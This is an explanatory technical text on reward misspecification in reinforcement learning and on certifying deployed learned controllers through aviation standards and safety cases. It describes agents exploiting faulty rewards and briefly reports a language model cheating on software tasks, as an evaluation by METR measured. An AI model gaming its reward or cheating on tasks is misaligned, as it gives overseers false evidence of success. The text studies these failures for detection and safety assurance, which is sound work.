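In a controlled study, Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. For each one they also defined a true reward, which they used only for evaluation. They trained networks whose sizes varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task, and checked whether larger networks earned less true reward.

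| Error in the reward | Example | Rewards tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong quantity | Average speed instead of commute time | 4 | 3 |
| Too narrow a scope | Speed measured only near the ramp | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five bad cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at some network size, as the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. Longer training also lowered the true reward in Riverraid, after first raising both the true and the faulty reward. In the traffic task, finer control of the car's acceleration lowered the true reward and left the faulty one about the same. An engineer therefore can't assume that a reward that worked for a small network will work for a larger one, or even for the same network after more training.

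The researchers made all nine rewards faulty on purpose, so five out of nine isn't a failure rate for ordinary rewards. Whether a result counts as a failure also depends on the true reward they chose. In the insulin task, the faulty reward measured the patient's health risk and the true reward measured the cost of treatment. The larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, which cost more than the avoided hospital visits saved, so their policy counted as misaligned even though many patients would prefer it.

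The most useful finding may be that a faulty reward can look fine in advance. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues studied, the faulty and true rewards had a clear positive correlation across runs, yet training on the faulty one could do harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes five environments in which the faulty reward correlated with the true one under an ordinary policy, but optimising it led to an exploit. The correlation covers only states that the ordinary policy visits. For example, faster traffic means shorter commutes as long as cars merge, but not once a car parks on the ramp.

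Keeping the new policy close to an ordinary one may help prevent exploits, but it matters how that closeness is measured. In the insulin task, *Correlated Proxies* found that keeping individual actions similar wasn't enough. Differences in which states the policies visit were a better sign of an exploit.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab (2025) tried to measure how often exploits occur, which case reports don't show, by running automatic detectors on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five algorithms. The frequency of exploits depended strongly on how often the agent received rewards and how well these matched the true objective. The measured frequency also depends on which exploits the detectors can identify, and an engineer can't assume it will be the same for a different task.

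Language models also find unintended solutions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated how long humans take on software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes 50% of the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, but over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement.

### Proving the wrong property

A formal proof wouldn't have caught most of these exploits if the property being proved was based on the score. If Krcah had asked for a proof that the creature's lowest block always rises at least 10 cm, the falling pole might well have passed. For the merging car, an engineer might ask for proofs that it never hits another vehicle and that the average traffic speed stays above 20 metres a second. A car parked on the ramp can satisfy both properties, and is easier to verify than a car that merges.

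Such proofs would be correct, but the proven properties leave out something people care about, as with the cart that drifts while its pole stays upright. No analysis of the network can reveal the omission, because what counts as an omission depends on what people want.

When a simulator has a bug, the result of verification can depend on which model the verifier uses. Verification using Feldt's code as the model would have confirmed that the recorded force stays low, whereas using the braking equations with exact arithmetic would have revealed the enormous force. It therefore helps to write the verifier's model separately from the simulator. A proof based on the wiring diagram of Thompson's circuit would not have applied to the actual circuit, because the diagram omits influences that the circuit needs.

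One easy check is to calculate what a useless policy would score. Thompson did this when he set the score of a plain wire to zero. The same check would have exposed the flaws in Krcah's first score, which a motionless tower can maximise, and in the two properties for the car. It wouldn't have exposed the lagoon strategy or the Q\*bert bug, because a designer would have had to think of those strategies first.

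*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends measuring performance on the real task separately from the training reward. For the boat, the share of races finished would have been enough to reveal the problem. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly and to look for loopholes in their own scores as an adversary would. Researchers found the falling poles and the Q\*bert exploits by watching, but people can watch only a small share of episodes.

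Pan and colleagues tested automatic detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. When given one good and one bad policy on a traffic task, the best detector for that task identified the bad one 89% of the time, but it did so only 45% of the time on the pandemic task, slightly worse than guessing.

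## Deployed agents and the evidence certification demands

A few agents trained by reinforcement learning have steered balloons, shaped plasmas and set speed limits in the real world. Nobody could prove that these agents behave well in every situation, so the people who deployed them had to make them acceptable in other ways.

### Balloons and plasmas

Loon, a sister company of Google, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. A balloon can steer only by rising or sinking into a wind that blows the right way, and it can measure the wind only where it is and where it has just been. Bellemare and colleagues trained a network to decide when to rise or sink and published the results in *Nature* in 2020. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020), the company's own account by its chief technology officer, describes a first test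 over Peru in July 2019, in which the learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target than a hand-written controller kept a nearby balloon.

A longer test over the Pacific lasted 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours. The balloons had to stay within 50 km of a fixed point, and the learned controller kept them in range more often while using less power. Loon then put the controller into normal operations. The company closed in 2021.

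Candido writes that a "safety assurance layer" surrounds the network, but he doesn't explain what it checks. He reports no failures, but a company would probably not report many in an account of its own product. The task also leaves room for error, because the controller acts minute by minute and, when a balloon drifts out of range, some people lose their connection for a while.

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave and colleagues trained a network to control 19 coils 10,000 times a second on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The network held the plasma in several shapes, and once held two separate plasmas at the same time. A conventional controller started each plasma and then handed over to the network, and each experiment lasted at most a few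 seconds.

Conventional controllers still did some things better. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey and colleagues (2023) tried to make the learned controller more accurate, shorten its training for new tasks, and reduce a persistent error in the plasma current. A conventional controller usually removes such an error by summing past errors and correcting more strongly as the sum grows, which a network without memory can't do. The new training method improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65% in simulation and cut training time to a third or less. Experiments on TCV supported the simulated results.

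Researchers have since applied the approach to another machine, in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026). Vertical position matters because a vertically stretched plasma that starts to drift up or down tends to speed up until it hits the wall. A small research machine survives this, but it could seriously damage one the size of a power plant.

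### A drone, a cruise control and a fighter jet

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes races between an autonomous drone called Swift and three human champions on a track with seven gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. It lost four races by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate, and two because it was slower. This is a great success in drone racing, but losing 32% of races through collisions implies a failure rate that would make the drone unusable for almost any other job.

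Swift has no information about its opponent's position. It always flies for the fastest expected time, even when it has a clear lead and could slow down without losing it. Human pilots can carry on after a crash if the drone still flies, but Swift wasn't trained to do this. Its vision system also assumes that the track looks as it did in training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. Before the final stage of training, the team recorded how the drone's sensors and motion on this track differed from the simulator. The result is therefore good evidence of how Swift performs on this track, but little evidence of how it would perform on others.

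Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a cruise controller to smooth out stop-and-go waves in dense traffic. They trained it on four drives recorded on Interstate 24 near Nashville and tested it on six others. In simulation, fuel use fell by over 15% on drives with many waves when 4% of the cars used the controller. The reward had to include penalties for leaving very large gaps, because a car can minimise its fuel consumption by stopping.

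A fixed rule overrides the network and brakes when

h ≤ 6 (v(1 + 4/30) + 1 − v′)

where h is the gap to the car in front in metres, v is the controlled car's speed and v′ is the front car's speed, both in metres per second. If both cars drive at 30 metres a second, the rule keeps them at least 30 metres apart. Lichtlé and colleagues say that they chose the numbers heuristically.

Under the rule, the controlled car brakes at only 3 metres per second squared. If the front car brakes at 8, about the most an ordinary car can manage, the gap closes in 3.5 seconds even though the controlled car starts braking at once, and the cars collide at a relative speed of 17 metres a second. So the rule is a sensible precaution in ordinary traffic, but it doesn't guarantee that the car avoids a collision. On the road, the car relies on its own emergency braking and the driver for that.

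The same research programme put learned controllers on I-24 in November 2022 as part of a 100-car test. The simulated controller set the car's acceleration directly. The road version only adjusted the settings of the car's built-in cruise control, so the manufacturer's safety functions stayed in control. The 15% saving comes from simulations of the version that set acceleration. The real saving is hard to measure because nobody can rerun the same rush hour without the controllers.

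The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified to test flight-control software. DARPA, the American defence research agency, announced in 2024 that learned agents had flown it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off, and DARPA says they never needed to during the dogfights. DARPA didn't publish who won. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so they tested a series of versions rather than one frozen policy.

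### Speed limits on Interstate 24

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed record, from the same motorway. The system covers 67 sets of overhead signs along 17 miles of road. Every 30 seconds, each controller chooses a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles an hour. The controllers all use copies of one network, which has five inputs: the speed and density of traffic at each of two nearby sensors, and the limit chosen for the next sign down the road.

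The team trained eight controllers on a simulated seven-mile stretch and tested 34 on a simulation of the full 17 miles. From January 2024 the policy ran on live traffic data without controlling any signs, so the engineers could see what it would have done. It began controlling the signs on 8 March 2024 and made about 34 million decisions in the next six months.

Four fixed rules limit what the signs can show:

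- A limit may exceed the limit at the next sign down the road by at most 10 miles an hour, so that drivers slow down in small steps. The program removes all other options before the network chooses.
- If the network picks 30 or 70 and this is far from the actual traffic speed, the program moves the limit closer to it.
- No limit may exceed the legal maximum for that stretch.
- No single sign may show a higher limit than both of its neighbours.

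The first rule holds for any network, trained or not, when the program applies it, but later corrections can undo it. Suppose the network chooses 70 for two neighbouring signs, and the third rule then lowers the one further along to 55. Drivers now face a drop of 15, which may be acceptable when the road is clear. An engineer therefore has to check the combined output of several safeguards rather than rely on a separate argument for each. Here the traffic centre's own software checks the limits again before posting them.

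According to Zhang and colleagues, the policy controls the signs without intervention from these safeguards up to 98% of the time. This figure excludes the signs with a lower legal maximum, where the third rule intervenes whenever the road is clear. With all signs included, it falls to 81% westbound and 87% eastbound. The 98% figure also covers the whole day, including hours such as three in the morning, when almost any policy would choose 70. In rush hour, when the choice matters, there was no intervention in 93% of westbound decisions and 86.5% of eastbound ones, again excluding the signs with a lower maximum.

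The system correctly warned drivers of slow traffic ahead 88.6% of the time, 14% better than the hand-written program it replaced, and gave false warnings 1.6% of the time. When an unexpected jam formed, it responded in under a minute on average, while the traffic centre's staff took more than nine minutes to record the event.

The crash rate fell by 26%, and the rate of secondary crashes, those caused by an earlier crash, fell by half. These preliminary figures compare the road before and after it had variable speed limits, so other changes between the years may have contributed. They also don't show that the learned policy prevents more crashes than the old program did.

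The 34 million decisions are also correlated, because neighbouring signs respond to the same traffic jam and do so again 30 seconds later, so they can't be counted as independent trials. If each day counts as one trial, six months gives 184 trials. Even if there had been no serious failures in that time, the zero-failure bound would only show, with 99% confidence, that they happen on fewer than 2.5% of days. The team had also put 16 software releases through its testing process by December 2024, so no single version produced the whole record.

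### What the deployments have in common

None of these accounts includes a proof about how the trained network behaves over time. In most cases, a safety layer, a pilot, a driver or a set of fixed rules could overrule the agent. The exception was Swift, which crashed often.

The deployments also limited the harm a bad decision could do. The balloons flew far above other traffic, the drone raced on a closed track, and operators could restart the tokamak if it lost its plasma. The road signs can't brake a car, and the team trained the policy assuming that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs. These choices probably explain more of the good safety record than the quality of the networks. Teams also have more reason to write up a deployment that went well than one they abandoned.

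Neuroevolution has almost no field record. The evolved controllers with published hardware tests, such as Nesti and colleagues' pendulum and Curcio, Cao and Caccamo's quadrotor, ran in laboratories. Some evolved designs have been used in practice, but not as controllers. NASA flew an evolved antenna on its ST5 satellites in 2006, and physicists at Fermilab used networks evolved with NEAT to select particle collisions for measuring the mass of the top quark. An engineer who wants to use an evolved controller therefore has little or no operating experience to cite, though this doesn't show that evolved controllers are less safe.

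### What aviation requires

Civil aviation has some of the strictest safety targets of any industry. For large aircraft, regulators set a limit on how often each type of failure may happen, based on its consequences. A catastrophic failure, which would probably destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people on board, may happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. The limit is about once in ten million hours for a hazardous failure and once in 100,000 for a major one. Even with no failures, Loon's 3,000 test hours would only show with 99% confidence that failures happen less than once in 650 hours, and no realistic amount of flying could show that the limit for catastrophic failures is met.

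Regulators don't ask for such a probability for the software itself. A program doesn't wear out the way a pump does, and nobody has a convincing way to measure how often a well-tested program contains a fatal mistake. Developers instead follow a process that becomes stricter as the consequences of an error get worse. The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C.

The developers start with requirements for what the software must do and refine them until a programmer can write code from them. Each requirement must lead to specific code, and all code must trace back to a requirement. Code that no requirement explains could do something nobody intended, so the developers have to remove or justify it. At the strictest level, the tests must make each decision in the code come out both true and false, and show that each condition within a decision can change its outcome by itself.

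A learned policy can pass these checks even when they reveal little about it. For example, the cart-pole policy pushes right when 0.1x + 0.3ẋ + 5θ + θ̇ is above zero. Its code traces directly to the requirement "compute the weighted sum and compare it with zero", and two tests, one for each push, cover it completely. They would cover it equally well if the weights were random, and no requirement explains why the weight on θ is 5 rather than 4. The code for a larger network is also a short loop of multiplications and additions, and the network's behaviour comes from the weights.

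The developers could declare the weights to be detailed requirements, which the code implements exactly. But they would have to show that these detailed requirements satisfy the original one, "keep the pole up", and that takes a proof about the whole run, which the standard's usual review and testing don't supply.

Researchers at the European Space Agency are working on this kind of proof for spacecraft. ESA's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) describes whole regions of trajectories with Taylor polynomials, as Evans and Armellin do, and adds strict bounds on the polynomials and an over-estimate of their error. The research project aims to certify quantities such as the closest distance between two spacecraft. The agency doesn't report a flight with such a certificate.

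Developers can also leave the network uncertified. ASTM F3269, a standard for aircraft with functions too complex to certify in the usual way, describes how to add a monitor and a backup to such a function. Developers apply the strict process to those two parts and treat the network as untrusted.

### Standards for machine learning

Several bodies are writing rules for machine learning, but most have started with supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. Supervised learning is easier to regulate because an assessor can inspect the examples. In reinforcement learning the policy generates its own data, so the assessor would have to judge the simulator and the reward instead.

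The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. It covers systems that assist a person or work with one. In November 2025 the agency published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI for comment. Like the guidance, they cover supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without known answers. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have a joint group for a more detailed aviation standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The group limited the standard's first issue to supervised learning.

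The gap can be wider in other industries. Fink, Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, note that IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants such as refineries, doesn't cover neural networks in safety systems. This matters in practice at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which has explored reinforcement learning for steering particle beams.

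Fink and colleagues do find some newer documents that cover machine learning, including ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles. These recommend formal verification for high-risk systems and divide the work between three specialists. A safety engineer might write that a tank must never overheat. A control engineer turns this into "the temperature stays below 60 °C", and a formal methods specialist turns that into a formula a verifier can read. The three often misunderstand each other because their fields use different terms, and they may have to repeat the process several times before the formula is right.

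UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles and similar products, requires the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. An independent assessor then examines it. The standard lists many topics that the argument has to address but doesn't set a passing score. It therefore allows a policy trained by any method, provided the developer can argue for it, and leaves the developer and the assessor with the hard question of what counts as enough evidence.

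The University of York's AMLAS method gives more guidance on the learned part of such an argument. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and integrating it. In 2025, York researchers published AMLAS-RL, an adaptation for reinforcement learning, and illustrated it with a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without a collision.

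| Document | Reinforcement learning | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | No specific provision | No specific provision |
| EASA guidance, second issue | Left for later | Excluded |
| ARP6983 / ED-324, first issue | Excluded | Excluded |
| IEC 61511 | Neural networks not considered | Neural networks not considered |
| UL 4600 | Allowed | Allowed if the safety case covers it |
| AMLAS | Covered by AMLAS-RL | Outside its scope |

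Excluding learning in service is reasonable, since nearly all the available evidence applies only to a frozen policy. A company can still collect data in service, train a new version offline and submit it for certification.

### An outline safety argument

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety argument for an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Its developers used Goal Structuring Notation, which diagrams how a claim is divided into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. They verified networks that interpret sonar images, analysed parts of the closed loop, and added monitors that run during the mission. The specialists in this work whose workshop led to the report still call the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved.

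A simpler example shows where such arguments tend to fail. Suppose a warehouse robot steers with a trained policy and meets people ten times an hour. A backup system brakes when the robot's laser scanner detects somebody too close. The company wants to claim that the robot hits a person at most once in a million hours.

| Step | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main danger is hitting a person while moving | Hazard analysis by safety engineers |
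| 2 | The robot runs exactly the policy that the engineers tested | Frozen weights and a check of the file at start-up |
| 3 | Without the backup, the policy would hit a person in at most 1% of encounters | 459 test encounters without a failure |
| 4 | If the scanner detects the person in time, the backup stops the robot before contact | Proof from the braking distance, with tests of the brakes |
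| 5 | When the policy fails, the scanner misses the person at most once in 100,000 times | **None** |

If all five claims are true, the rate of collisions is at most 10 × 1/100 × 1/100,000, or one in a million hours.

The third step also has a weakness, because the test encounters have to resemble those in the warehouse. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on grasping space debris in which tests on a physical robot revealed problems with requirements that had looked fine in simulation. A company can fix this by running the 459 encounters in the warehouse itself, with dummies in place of people.

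The fifth step is much harder to show. Testing it would take about 460,000 encounters without a miss, all of them encounters in which the policy fails. The policy and the backup also depend on the same scanner.

Suppose the scanner overlooks one person in a thousand, perhaps somebody kneeling beside a shelf. If these misses were independent of the policy's failures, the robot would hit somebody about once in 10,000 hours. But the policy can't avoid a person the scanner has missed, so the policy and the backup both fail on every miss, and the robot hits somebody about once in 100 hours. The third and fourth claims can both be true even at that rate.

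Proofs about the network that interprets the scanner's readings would help only a little. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance by Grese and Pasareanu published by York, explains that the usual robustness proofs cover only small regions around individual inputs. Such a proof might show that the network still detects a particular standing person when the readings change slightly, but it wouldn't cover the person kneeling by the shelf. Grouping similar examples and verifying a region around the centre of each group covers more, but still only regions near the recorded data.

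Grese and Pasareanu suggest using the verified regions as guards while the system runs. The robot could drop to a very low speed whenever its readings fall outside all of these regions. This makes unfamiliar situations safer but slows the robot down, and it doesn't help if a person goes undetected and the readings look like those from an ordinary empty aisle.

The company could instead add a bumper that cuts the power on contact and limit the robot's speed so that a touch does no harm. The fifth claim would then be about a switch, whose failure rate engineers know how to measure, rather than a scanner that has the same blind spots as the policy. Or it could keep people out of the aisles while the robot is moving.
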